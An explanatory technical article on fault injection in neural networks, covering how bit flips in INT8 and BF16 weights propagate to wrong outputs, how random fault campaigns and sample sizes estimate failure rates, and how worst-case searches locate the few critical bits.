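# Fault injection as a tool for testing, defending and explaining neural networks

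## What a fault is, and what fault injection does to a network

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting part of a computing system and recording how its behaviour changes. Engineers can do this physically, for example by forcing a voltage onto a pin of a chip, or in software, by overwriting a value in memory. In a neural network, the usual target is a stored number. For example, a researcher inverts one bit of one weight, runs the altered network and an unaltered copy on the same inputs, and compares their outputs.

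Researchers now propose using fault injection to test how well a neural network withstands damage, to help defend it, and to explain what its weights do. Only testing resembles what engineers first developed the technique for.

### Origins in dependable computing

By the 1970s, engineers were injecting faults into hardware to test computers built to survive breakdowns. These computers have mechanisms that detect a malfunction, isolate the bad part and recover, but the mechanisms are idle while the machine works normally. Waiting for natural breakdowns to exercise them could take years, so engineers caused the breakdowns themselves. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) proposed a method for injecting physical faults into a working prototype.

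Some early fault injection tools used elaborate hardware. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes Messaline, a French tool that could disturb up to 32 points of a circuit at once. Engineers used it on a computerised railway control system. FIST, a Swedish tool, exposed one of two processors in a vacuum chamber to heavy-ion radiation. The other served as a reference, so any difference between the two revealed a flipped bit. Software tools such as Ftape, from the University of Illinois, later flipped bits in registers and memory without special hardware.

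In work on neural networks, a fault-free run takes the place of the reference processor. The experimenter compares it with a fault campaign, which is a series of runs that each have known injected faults. As Hsueh and colleagues pointed out, fault injection examines only emulated faults and cannot yield a figure such as the mean time between failures. This limitation also applies to neural networks. A campaign estimates *p*, the probability that a fault of the injected kind leads to a wrong result. The failure rate of a deployed machine is roughly *p* multiplied by the rate at which such faults occur, and that rate has to be measured on machines in the field.

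### One weight in two number formats

A neural network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns each input into an output. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Weights and activations are both stored in memory as bits, and the harm a flipped bit can do depends heavily on the number format.

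Large networks often run on quantised weights, meaning weights stored in few bits. In the INT8 format each weight is an 8-bit integer between −128 and 127, and a whole row or block of weights shares one scale factor. Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bit Becomes a Story*, a paper on models that write captions for images, use a common rule for the conversion:

*s* = max|*w*| / 127, *q* = round(*w* / *s*), *w* ≈ *s* × *q*

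*w* is the original weight, *s* the scale and *q* the stored integer. If the largest weight in a row is 0.508, the scale is 0.004, and a weight of 0.02 becomes the integer 5, or 00000101 in binary. The integers use two's complement, in which the leftmost bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the rightmost bit turns 5 into 4, while flipping the leftmost bit, the sign bit, turns it into 5 − 128 = −123.

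BF16 (bfloat16) is a 16-bit floating-point format, closer to scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent *E*, and seven bits give a fraction *F*, also known as the mantissa. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128)

The BF16 value nearest to 0.02 has *E* = 121 and *F* = 36, so it equals 2^−6 × 1.28125, or about 0.02002. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to *E*, raising it to 249, and so multiplies the weight by 2^128.

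| Format | Flipped bit | Stored bits after the flip | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | none | 00000101 | 0.02 |
| INT8 | lowest bit | 00000100 | 0.016 |
| INT8 | second-highest bit | 01000101 | 0.276 |
| INT8 | sign bit | 10000101 | −0.492 |
| BF16 | none | 0 01111001 0100100 | 0.02002 |
| BF16 | lowest fraction bit | 0 01111001 0100101 | 0.02014 |
| BF16 | sign bit | 1 01111001 0100100 | −0.02002 |
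| BF16 | second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111001 0100100 | about 1.1 × 10^−21 |
| BF16 | top exponent bit | 0 11111001 0100100 | about 6.8 × 10^36 |

INT8 limits how much a flip can change a weight. A flip of bit *b*, counting from zero at the right, changes the weight by *s* × 2^*b*, so the largest possible change is 128 × 0.004 = 0.512, barely more than the largest weight in the row. BF16 has no comparable limit. Every weight smaller than 2 in size has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and nearly all the weights of a typical network are that small. Multiplying the damaged weight of 6.8 × 10^36 by an activation above about 50 gives a result too large for BF16 to represent, so it becomes infinity. Later steps may then produce NaN, the "not a number" code for an undefined result. *SBFA* (2025), a paper on single-bit attacks against language models, reports that flips in floating-point weights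 often push them to extreme values or cause numerical errors at runtime. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would avoid such flips.

Flipping the sign bit also has different effects in the two formats. In BF16 it negates the weight, so a weight of 0.02 changes by 0.04. In INT8 it shifts the weight by 128 steps, which makes the sign bit the most damaging of the eight bits to flip.

In experiments, floating-point numbers are fragile in their exponent bits. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter language model for 1,000 steps while flipping a chosen bit in a 32-bit GPU register, and repeated this for all 32 positions. Flips in fraction and sign bits had no noticeable effect on the final loss. Flips in four exponent positions raised the loss by more than the normal variation between runs, and flips in six others produced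 NaN.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tests trained language models that compute in float16, a format with only five exponent bits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model Phi scored 62.79% with the top exponent bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% with any other bit flipped. The paper also found BF16 more vulnerable than float16 and attributes this to BF16's larger exponent field. The worked example supports this, since the same flip in float16 multiplies a weight by 2^16 and turns 0.02 into about 1,311, which is still a large error but about 33 orders of magnitude smaller than the BF16 result.

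### From a flipped bit to a wrong label

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from correct service in what reaches the user. The failure of one component is a fault for the next, so what counts as the original fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For a neural network, it is convenient to treat a flipped bit as the fault. The wrong values that the network computes with it are then errors, and a wrong label at the end is a failure.

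A hypothetical classifier illustrates the whole chain. Its last layer computes one score for "cat" and one for "dog", and it outputs the label with the higher score. For one photograph of a cat, the cat score is 2.10 and the dog score is 1.40. The INT8 weight of 0.02 from the table is multiplied by an activation of 4.0, which adds 0.08 to the cat score.

Now a fault flips the weight's sign bit. The weight becomes −0.492 and its contribution becomes −1.968. The cat score drops from 2.10 to 0.052, which is an error. The dog score is still 1.40, so the classifier outputs "dog", which is a failure. The hardware raises no alarm, because −0.492 is a valid weight. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for a wrong result produced without any error signal.

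If the fault hits the lowest bit instead, the weight becomes 0.016 and the cat score 2.084. The score is wrong, but the label is still "cat", so the network has masked the fault. Only one of the eight bits in this weight is critical for this photograph, meaning that flipping it changes the label. Flipping either of two others lowers the cat score by at most 0.064, far less than the margin of 0.70, and flipping any of the remaining five raises it.

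A fault can also have no effect. Many networks set negative activations to zero. If a second photograph produces an activation of zero where the first produced 4.0, the damaged weight multiplies zero, and the sign-bit flip changes nothing. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It stays dormant until an input produces a nonzero activation there, so the result of a campaign depends on its test inputs as well as its faults. Hsueh and colleagues described the same effect in conventional software, where many faults that a tool called Ferrari injected into system libraries went undetected because programs seldom ran the affected routines.

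Avižienis and colleagues give general reasons why some errors never reach the user. The system may contain redundancy, planned or not, or it may never use the wrong value, or it may overwrite it. Neural networks have a good deal of unplanned redundancy. A classifier also discards its scores at the last step and keeps only the label with the highest one.

They add that failures can be "subjective and disputable", which causes more trouble for neural networks than for railway computers. A network makes mistakes even without a fault, and a flipped bit occasionally corrects one. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether a failure means an output that differs from the fault-free output or an output that is wrong. For a model that writes sentences, the experimenter also has to decide how much a sentence may change before the change counts as a failure.

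### Fault models

The example used a fault model in which one bit of a stored weight flips at a time. A fault model is a set of assumptions about which faults can occur, where, how often and for how long. How robust a network appears can depend heavily on the fault model.

A fault can occur in a weight, an activation or the arithmetic itself. A wrong weight affects every input that uses it, whereas a wrong activation lasts only until the network finishes processing the current input. In a language model, a wrong activation can still spoil the rest of an answer, because each new word depends on earlier computations. In their paper on *enpheeph*, a software framework for injecting faults into neural networks, Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2022) explain that software written without detailed knowledge of the underlying platform can directly access only the weights and the outputs of layers.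 Faults injected there represent faults in memory. A fault inside a multiplier circuit is harder to imitate, and the experimenter usually has to alter a result to match the fault's presumed effect.

The most common kind of fault is a bit flip, which inverts a bit. The main alternative is a stuck value, which holds a bit at 0 or 1. The two can have very different effects. If the sign bit of the weight 00000101 (0.02) is stuck at 0, the weight doesn't change, because that bit is already 0. Flipping the same bit changes the weight to −0.492.

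Colucci and colleagues divide faults by duration into transient ones, which disappear after a short time, and permanent ones, which cannot be repaired. A wrong weight can persist even when its cause was transient. For example, a particle striking a memory cell can corrupt a weight, and the network then uses the wrong value for every input until the operator reloads the model. Reloading would not fix a memory cell that is permanently stuck.

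Many studies state the fault rate as a bit error rate, the probability that any given stored bit flips. At a rate of 3 × 10^−4, a model with 100 million INT8 weights would have about 240,000 flipped bits. Other studies, including Colucci and colleagues, count faults per parameter, a rate that must be divided by the number of bits in a parameter to compare it with a bit error rate. Studies of deliberate attacks generally fix a small number of flips and let the attacker choose the bits.

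*Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped bits at random, at a rate of 3 × 10^−4, in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Some trials ended in severe degradation, although people often expect random flips to do little in a model with so many spare parameters. The study then replayed the faults from representative bad trials one at a time and found single flips that could reproduce the collapse. INT8 therefore limits the change in a weight without limiting the change in the output. Reporting only the average over trials would have hidden these failures.

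A fault model is also an assumption about which faults really occur, and it can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues list wrong assumptions of this kind among the reasons fault-tolerant systems fail. One of their examples is treating failures as independent when they share a common cause. Using a bit error rate normally means assuming such independence, since each bit flips regardless of its neighbours.

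### The three proposed uses

Haider and colleagues write in their abstract that their work "opens pathways for robustness testing, adversarial defense, and explainable AI". Their method, BLADE, looks for weight bits whose flips change what a caption says but leave it fluent. Their experiments compare BLADE with other ways of choosing bits, so the three uses are still prospects, and each would need evidence beyond a successful attack.

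Faults injected for testing have to represent faults that could occur outside the experiment. To support a claim about ordinary hardware, testers need bit flips that resemble the ones such hardware produces in location, type and rate, and inputs like those the network will meet in use. Claims about the worst case require a search for the most damaging bits, because random sampling can miss a single critical bit among billions. A proof that no set of flips within some limit can do more than a stated amount of harm is better still.

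"Adversarial defense" could mean protection against an attacker who flips bits in the weights. The evidence for that would be a hardened network that fails less often under the same fault model, keeps its accuracy when there are no faults, and withstands an attacker who knows how the hardening works. But in machine learning the phrase more often refers to defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err while its weights stay intact. A network that tolerates flipped bits may or may not tolerate adversarial examples, and the only way to find out is to attack it with them. Haider and colleagues exclude changes to the input from their threat model, so their results bear only on protection against bit flips.

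Explaining a network with fault injection requires stronger evidence than testing or defending it. In the cat example, flipping one bit of one weight changed the label from "cat" to "dog", but that doesn't show that the weight encodes something about cats. Setting the same weight to zero, which researchers call ablation, lowers the cat score only from 2.10 to 2.02 and leaves the label unchanged. The weight had little effect until the fault made it about 25 times larger and reversed its sign. The change of label therefore mostly reflected the place value of the sign bit and the size of the activation that the weight multiplied. To explain what a weight does, an experimenter would have to show that flips there affect one kind of content and leave others alone, that they do so on images not used to choose the bits, and that equally large disturbances to other weights do not have the same effect.

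## Average-case robustness: what random fault campaigns measure

Most fault campaigns on neural networks pick their faults at random and report how often the network fails. They estimate the failure rate

*p* = P(the network fails on input *x* in the presence of fault *f*),

where *f* is a random fault from the fault model and *x* is a random input from the task. Average-case robustness is 1 − *p*. Some campaigns measure a loss instead, such as the drop in accuracy, and average it over faults and inputs. Either way, one fault that ruins every output counts the same as a hundred faults that each ruin one output in a hundred.

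### The steps of a campaign

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical campaign on two image networks. A small LeNet reads handwritten digits, and Tiny YOLO finds objects in photographs. Both store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each fault is a single weight bit stuck at 0 or 1.

The campaign first runs the fault-free network on all the test images to get the "golden" predictions. The software then draws a random list of faults, each specified by a layer, a connection, a bit and the value that bit is stuck at. It injects the first fault, runs every test image through the damaged network, compares the predictions with the golden ones, removes the fault and moves on to the next.

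Each comparison has one of three outcomes. The fault is masked if the output stays exactly the same. It is safe if the top label stays the same and its confidence score moves by less than 5%. It is unsafe if the label changes or the score moves by more than that. The failure rate is the share of outcomes that are unsafe.

Testing every fault is rarely possible. LeNet's largest layer has 3.2 million weights and about 205 million possible stuck-bit faults. Ruospo and colleagues tested each fault on 37 images, at about 47 milliseconds per image, so an exhaustive test of the layer would have taken their server about 11 years. A random sample of 9,604 faults takes less than five hours.

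Several software tools automate these steps. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) presents PyTorchALFI, which generates all the faults before the campaign starts and saves them to a file. A tester can then inject the same faults into the original network and a hardened copy, so that differences between the faults don't skew the comparison. The tool also separates silent errors from runs that produce infinity or NaN, which software can detect.

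Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often choose each token partly at random, so two runs can differ even without a fault. LLMFI, the tool used in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, removes this randomness with greedy decoding, which always chooses the highest-scoring token. Any difference from the fault-free text then comes from the fault. A deployed model that samples its tokens may have a different failure rate.

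### How many injections are enough

The usual way to choose the sample size comes from work on integrated circuits, *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009). Ruospo and colleagues use its formula:

*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p*(1 − *p*)))

*N* is the number of possible faults, *n* the number to inject, *e* the margin of error and *p* the expected failure rate. The constant *t* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Testers don't know *p* in advance, so they usually set it to 0.5, which maximizes *p*(1 − *p*) and therefore the sample size.

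The formula is based on the standard error of a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting *t* times this error equal to *e* and solving for *n* gives *t*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*². For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, this is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604. The remaining terms reduce the sample when *N* is small, because each injected fault then covers a noticeable part of the population. LeNet's first layer, with 153,600 possible faults, requires a sample of 9,039. For very large networks, the required sample stays at 9,604.

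Suppose 120 of 9,604 injections end in failure. The estimated failure rate is 1.25%, and the same standard error formula with *p* = 0.0125 gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 percentage points on either side. This is much narrower than one point on either side because failures were far rarer than 50%.

This interval accounts only for the random sampling of faults, not for the choice of images, and running more images per fault doesn't increase the number of faults sampled. Ruospo and colleagues tested YOLO on seven images. On one of them, a crowded picture of horses, damaged networks detected a single sheep, and faults in the first layer produced 10% more unsafe outcomes. A different set of seven images could have given a noticeably different failure rate with the same reported margin of error.

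The sample also needs enough faults in each important part of the network. LeNet's largest layer holds 98% of its weights, so a uniform sample of 9,604 faults would include only about seven in the first layer. Ruospo and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample for each layer. They found about 50% more unsafe faults in LeNet's convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, than in its fully connected layers. To combine per-layer results into a rate for the whole network, a tester has to weight each layer's rate by its share of the possible faults.

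### What zero failures leaves open

A campaign with no failures puts an upper limit on the network's failure rate but does not prove that the network is safe. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For small *p*, this limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 9,604 runs, it is about 0.03%.

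That rate is small, but large models have many bits. A model with 8 billion INT8 parameters has 6.4 × 10^10 bits, and 0.03% of them is about 20 million. In the table, a fault is critical if it makes the network fail the test.

| Faults under test | Possible faults | Injections | Critical faults still possible after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck bits in LeNet's first layer | 153,600 | 9,039 | about 50 |
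| Stuck bits in LeNet's largest layer | 205,520,896 | 9,604 | about 64,000 |
| Bit flips in an 8-billion-parameter INT8 model | 6.4 × 10^10 | 9,604 | about 20 million |

Lowering the upper limit for the largest model to 1,000 critical bits would take about 192 million runs without a failure. Whether a limit that low is needed depends on where the faults come from. If a random flip has at most a 0.03% chance of doing harm, an operator who expects one flip a year has little to worry about, but an attacker who can choose the bit needs only one of the 20 million critical bits the model could have.

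### Rare collapses behind a good average

Random campaigns sometimes hit critical bits, especially when each trial flips many at once. *Rotated Robustness* ran 500 trials on OPT-125M at a bit error rate of 3 × 10^−4, each with a different random seed, and measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity stayed close to its normal level in most trials. In 26 of them (5.2%), it rose above 100, the threshold for a catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The 95% interval for the failure rate is roughly 3.5% to 7.5%.

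The median of these trials would not reflect the collapses. The worst trial alone adds almost 13 points to the mean, which a reader could mistake for slight damage in every trial.

The 5.2% is a rate per trial, and each trial flips a very large number of bits. In the four larger models tested at the same bit error rate, the average ranged from about 860,000 to 15.7 million flips per trial. We can still use the rate to roughly estimate how many critical bits OPT-125M has, if we assume that every collapse came from hitting at least one of *K* critical bits. The chance of missing them all is then about e^(−0.0003*K*), and setting that to 0.948 gives a *K* of about 180. This is a strong assumption, because the paper traced only representative collapses back to single flips. But if it is roughly right, a standard campaign of 9,604 single flips would have had less than a 1% chance of hitting any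 of these bits, which are scattered among several hundred million, and would almost certainly have found no failures.

The traced flips all hit weights that multiply the same activation channel. Its values reach about 6, while those of its neighbours mostly stay within 0.2 of zero, so the same change in a weight does about 30 times as much damage there.

The larger models went through 1,000 trials each. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B received almost the same number of flips per trial, yet Llama failed once and Qwen 34 times. With the paper's defence, which rotates the weights and activations, none of the four models failed, though the paper cautions that this doesn't mean zero risk. For zero failures in 1,000 trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Undefended Llama-2-7B had failed in only 0.1% of trials, so its failure count can't show that the defence helped.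 The highest perplexity in any trial is better evidence, since it was 934 without the defence and 6.36 with it.

An average can also hide fairly common failures. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (Coalson, Aahad and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that turn a written prompt into a short video. These models start from noise and remove it over many steps, reusing the same weights at each step. For each model and type of fault, the researchers generated videos for 550 prompts 100 times, with a new random fault for every video. One type of fault flipped two bits of a single weight, because the error-correcting memory in modern GPUs repairs single flips. The other flipped one bit of an activation.

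The overall benchmark score fell by only 0.3% to 3.7%. Coalson and colleagues then inspected 300 of the videos by eye, 150 made with a damaged weight and 150 with a damaged activation. Of the videos made with a damaged weight, 28% had changed substantially; for example, one had gained a tree and another had turned into static. For damaged activations, the share was 7%. The 28% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, but even about 21% is far more than a reader would expect from a 3.7% drop in score.

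### Bit positions and stored values

Much of the average damage comes from a few bit positions. For Latte, one of the three video models, Coalson and colleagues grouped the two-bit faults by the position of the higher flipped bit and averaged the change over 16 quality measures. Faults whose higher flipped bit was the top exponent bit caused an average drop of 46.3%, compared with at most 3.4% for any other position.

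There are 120 ways to choose two of 16 bit positions, and the top exponent bit is the higher of the two in 14 of them. These faults make up about 12% of the total but account for about 5.4 points of an overall drop of some 6.4%, or roughly 85% of the damage. This may understate the top exponent bit's share, because a fault that flips both it and the sign bit is counted under the sign bit, which is the higher of the two.

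Exponent bits have been the weak spot in quite different networks. In the campaign on LeNet and YOLO, all the unsafe faults were in exponent bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found the same weakness in language models. However, Phi's highest BoolQ score with a flipped bit was 92.89%, well above the 84.00% it scored without faults in the main experiment. The two experiments presumably used different samples of questions, so comparing bit positions with each other is safer than comparing them with the fault-free score.

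Findings about how much the fault's layer matters have been less consistent. In Latte, the average drop ranged only from 4.8% to 7.3% across blocks of layers. In the language models, accuracy fell further when the fault hit an activation in the last three or four blocks, where few computations remain to dampen the error.

The effect of a bit flip depends on the weight's value as well as the bit's position. In a 32-bit float, as in BF16, flipping the top exponent bit makes a small weight enormous. In a weight of 3, that bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to reduce the number of injections.

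TreeFI first counts how often each value occurs in a layer. For each bit position, it then divides the range of values into intervals within which flipping that bit changes the value by a similar amount. From the size of the change it gives each interval *k* a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, and it distributes the injections in proportion to

*W*ₖ × √(*r*ₖ(1 − *r*ₖ)),

where *W*ₖ is the share of the layer's values that lie in the interval. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *r*ₖ. Intervals where a flip almost always or almost never does harm need few injections, and common intervals with uncertain outcomes get more. The final estimate is the sum of the failure rates measured in the intervals, each multiplied by *W*ₖ.

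Bires and colleagues wanted a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence for every combination of layer and bit position. The plain formula would require up to about 16,600 injections per combination, which is why their totals are much larger than 9,604. On the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, TreeFI needed 79,426 injections and an hour and a half. An earlier statistical method needed 753,050 injections and more than 14 hours, and an iterative one needed 1,043,629 injections.

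The estimates from TreeFI and the earlier methods differed by far less than the margin. For weights, this only shows that one sample agrees with another. For ResNet8's activations, Bires and colleagues also injected all 9.4 million possible faults, and TreeFI's estimates from 34,934 injections stayed within the margin. TreeFI measures the average with less computation, but it is no better suited to finding rare critical bits. Its risk score reflects how much a flip changes a value but leaves out the activation that a damaged weight will multiply, which was the common factor in the collapses traced in OPT-125M.

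### Why the measured rate changes

The language-model experiments in *Not All Errors Are Equal* show that the effect of a fault depends on the task and on when the fault occurs. They tested three models, with about 4 to 8.5 billion parameters, on 13 tasks, using ten separate single-bit injections for each question. The flips hit weights or activations while the model read the prompt, produced its first token or produced a later one. Averaged over the three models, the largest loss was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks that required longer answers. Some individual results were worse, such as Gemma's loss of 5.31 points on HumanEval, a programming test.

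In a multiple-choice task, the first token usually determines the answer. On BoolQ, activation faults during the first token lowered scores by 4.2 points on average, while faults during later tokens did not lower them. A campaign that injected faults only during later tokens would have made the models look perfectly robust.

A model that scores near chance without faults can also look more robust than it is, because it has little accuracy to lose. On XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in languages that include Haitian Creole and Estonian, the models averaged 55.7%, not far above guessing, and faults lowered their accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

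The prompt also affects robustness to faults. Raising the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to ten increased Phi's accuracy under faults on a set of science questions from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable.

Faults occasionally correct mistakes, so the drop in accuracy understates how many answers changed. If faults spoil 8% of all answers and correct 3%, accuracy falls by five points, although 11% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. The share of changed outputs better measures how often a fault alters what a user receives.

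The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. If a fault lowers a classifier's confidence in the correct label from 90% to 80%, Ruospo and colleagues would call the fault unsafe, but Bires and colleagues, who count only changes of label, would record no failure. In the OPT-125M trials, a perplexity of 99 would have counted as a success.

The choice of fault model can change the measured rate by a large factor. In an example from Gräfe and colleagues, a single fault per image made VGG-16, an image classifier, produce silent errors 11.8% of the time. The faults hit only the 8 exponent bits of each 32-bit weight. If flips in the other 24 bits did no harm, spreading the faults evenly over all 32 would lower the rate to about 3%.

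Howard (2025), in *GoldenTransformer*, restricted the faults in the opposite way. His tool for testing language models flips only fraction bits. In a small trial on GPT-2, with 100 short lines of text and 30 random seeds, faults in only one of ten layers raised perplexity significantly. Ten comparisons at the 95% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time even if no layer were sensitive. The trial does not show how flips in exponent bits affect GPT-2.

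Faults injected into the instructions that a GPU executes can produce much worse results. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports a "functional probability" for each model, which measures how likely it is to keep working. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, this fell to 36.4% for GPT2-large and 25.0% for Llama3.2-1B after eight injections. On the same test, the single flips in *Not All Errors Are Equal* lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points on average. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, the number and type of faults, and the measure all differ. The instruction-level study also found no general benefit from size, and some larger models degraded faster than smaller ones.

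A failure rate is therefore specific to the network, the task and the fault model. Ruospo and colleagues warn that even updating the network's weights could change the rate, so a developer who retrains the network would have to repeat the campaign.

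## Worst-case robustness: finding and bounding the most damaging bits

A random campaign can easily miss the few bits that would ruin a network, and an attacker who can choose what to flip needs only one of them. Worst-case robustness describes how a network holds up under the most damaging faults that a fault model allows. The fault model has to include a budget *k*, the number of bits that may flip at once. If *A* is the fault-free accuracy and *A*(*F*) the accuracy after flipping every bit in a set *F*, the worst-case damage is

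*D*ₖ = the maximum of *A* − *A*(*F*) over all sets *F* of at most *k* bits.

A smaller *D*ₖ means a more robust network. *RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026) instead looks for the smallest set of flips that pushes accuracy below a chosen threshold. For both measures, a single damaging set of flips determines the result, however many harmless sets there are.

*D*ₖ can be large even in networks that tolerate random faults. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers, and for many of them even 100,000 flips did not consistently lower accuracy. When they chose the bits, two flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50. Two chosen flips also lowered a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 78% to 0%. These results do not show whether anyone could flip exactly those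 bits in a real machine.

### Why testing everything fails

Testing every bit is possible when the network is very small and only one flip is allowed. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) tested a 5.8-kilobyte model that reads handwritten digits on a commercial AI chip. They flipped each of the file's roughly 47,000 bits in turn and ran the damaged model on 10,000 images. About 21% of the flips crashed the program, froze the hardware or reduced the model's accuracy by at least a fifth.

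Only about 15 of the dangerous bits were in the part of the file that holds weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), or 0.33% of the bits there. Flipping the worst of them lowered accuracy from 93.12% to 46.28%. In the code for the network's layers, between 22% and 35% of the bits were dangerous, partly because this chip stores the scale factors of the quantised numbers inside its instructions. Flipping the top bit of a scale factor of 134 turns it into 6, which forces most of a layer's outputs to the ends of the 8-bit range. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, more than half of such flips reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. A search confined to weights would have missed these faults, so researchers need to state which bits a worst-case claim covers.

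Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible as models grow. At one second per test, trying every single flip in an 8-billion-parameter INT8 model would take about 2,000 years. For sets of five flips among its 6.4 × 10^10 bits, the number of combinations is

(6.4 × 10^10)^5 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 9 × 10^51.

Khalil and colleagues round the number of tests to 10^50, which is too low by a factor of about 90, but either number is far too many to run. So a practical search has to predict which flips are worth testing.

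### Predicting the damage from a gradient

The usual prediction starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a classifier, it is commonly −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Multiplying it by the change in the weight that a flip would cause gives a first-order sensitivity score:

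score = gradient × change in the weight ≈ change in the loss.

In the earlier cat classifier example, the cat score was 2.10 and the dog score 1.40, which correspond to probabilities of 66.8% and 33.2%, so the loss is −ln(0.668) = 0.403. For this loss, the gradient with respect to the cat score is minus the probability of "dog", or −0.332. The weight of 0.02 multiplies an activation of 4.0, so its gradient is −0.332 × 4.0 = −1.327. The table compares the scores of three bit flips with the true changes in the loss.

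| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.004 | +0.0053 | +0.0053 |
| Second-highest | +0.256 | −0.340 | −0.239 |
| Sign | −0.512 | +0.680 | +1.176 |

The score is almost exact for the smallest change and inaccurate for the largest, but it correctly ranks the sign bit as the most harmful. It also takes little computation, because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients of all the weights, and scoring each bit then takes a single multiplication.

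Some methods do without gradients. DNL, the method that Galil and colleagues propose, ranks weights mainly by their size and needs neither data nor a run of the network. This works for sign bits in floating-point formats because flipping one changes the weight by twice its size. Khalil and colleagues mix the two ideas. Their score for weight *i* is

*S*ᵢ = α × |gradientᵢ| / ‖all gradients‖ + (1 − α) × |*w*ᵢ| / ‖all weights‖,

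where α sets the balance and the double bars denote the overall length of each list of numbers. The search can concentrate on the weights at the top of the ranking because the damage appears to be very unevenly spread. In ResNet-18, *SANAI* (2026), a paper on protecting weights with error-correcting codes, locates it in the top 1% of weights, although this figure rests on an estimated damage score for each weight.

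### Where the prediction fails

A gradient describes the effect of a small change in a weight, but flipping an exponent bit changes the weight enormously. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit turned the weight of 0.02 into about 6.8 × 10^36. The gradient then gives an estimated drop in loss of 9 × 10^36, which is impossible because the loss is 0.403 and can't go below zero. The flip actually makes the cat score gigantic. The loss on this photograph drops to almost nothing, but any photograph of a dog that produces a positive activation at the same place also gets the label "cat".

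A saturated gradient causes the opposite mistake. When a classifier is nearly certain, small changes in its scores barely affect the loss, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose that on another photograph the cat score leads by 10 and the activation is 30. The gradient is only −0.0014, and the predicted rise in the loss from the sign-bit flip is 0.0007, which is less than the rise predicted for the harmless lowest-bit flip on the first photograph. The sign-bit flip actually lowers the cat score by 15.36, raises the loss by 5.36 and changes the label to "dog".

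Adding up the scores of several flips can also mislead, because the flips may interact. Galil and colleagues explain this with a small filter that multiplies each pixel in a patch of an image by a weight and adds up the results. Flipping the signs of weights *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ changes the filter's output by −2(*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ), where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the pixels. An edge detector typically has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the two terms partly cancel. Averaged over many patches, the squared change is

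4 × (*w*ᵢ²Σᵢᵢ + *w*ⱼ²Σⱼⱼ + 2*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼΣᵢⱼ),

where Σᵢᵢ and Σⱼⱼ are the variances of the pixels and Σᵢⱼ is their covariance. With weights of 1 and −1, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, one flip gives an average squared change of 4, and both flips together give 0.8. The second flip undoes most of the damage.

Progressive bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan introduced in 2019, reduces these problems by alternating prediction with measurement. It uses gradients to shortlist bits, measures the loss with the shortlisted flips in place, keeps the most damaging choice and recomputes the gradients before searching for the next bit. But it never reverses a choice, and it can miss flips that do damage only in combination. If two weights carry the same signal and the network needs only one of them, flipping a bit in either weight alone does no damage, so a step-by-step search may not select the first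 flip needed to disrupt both.

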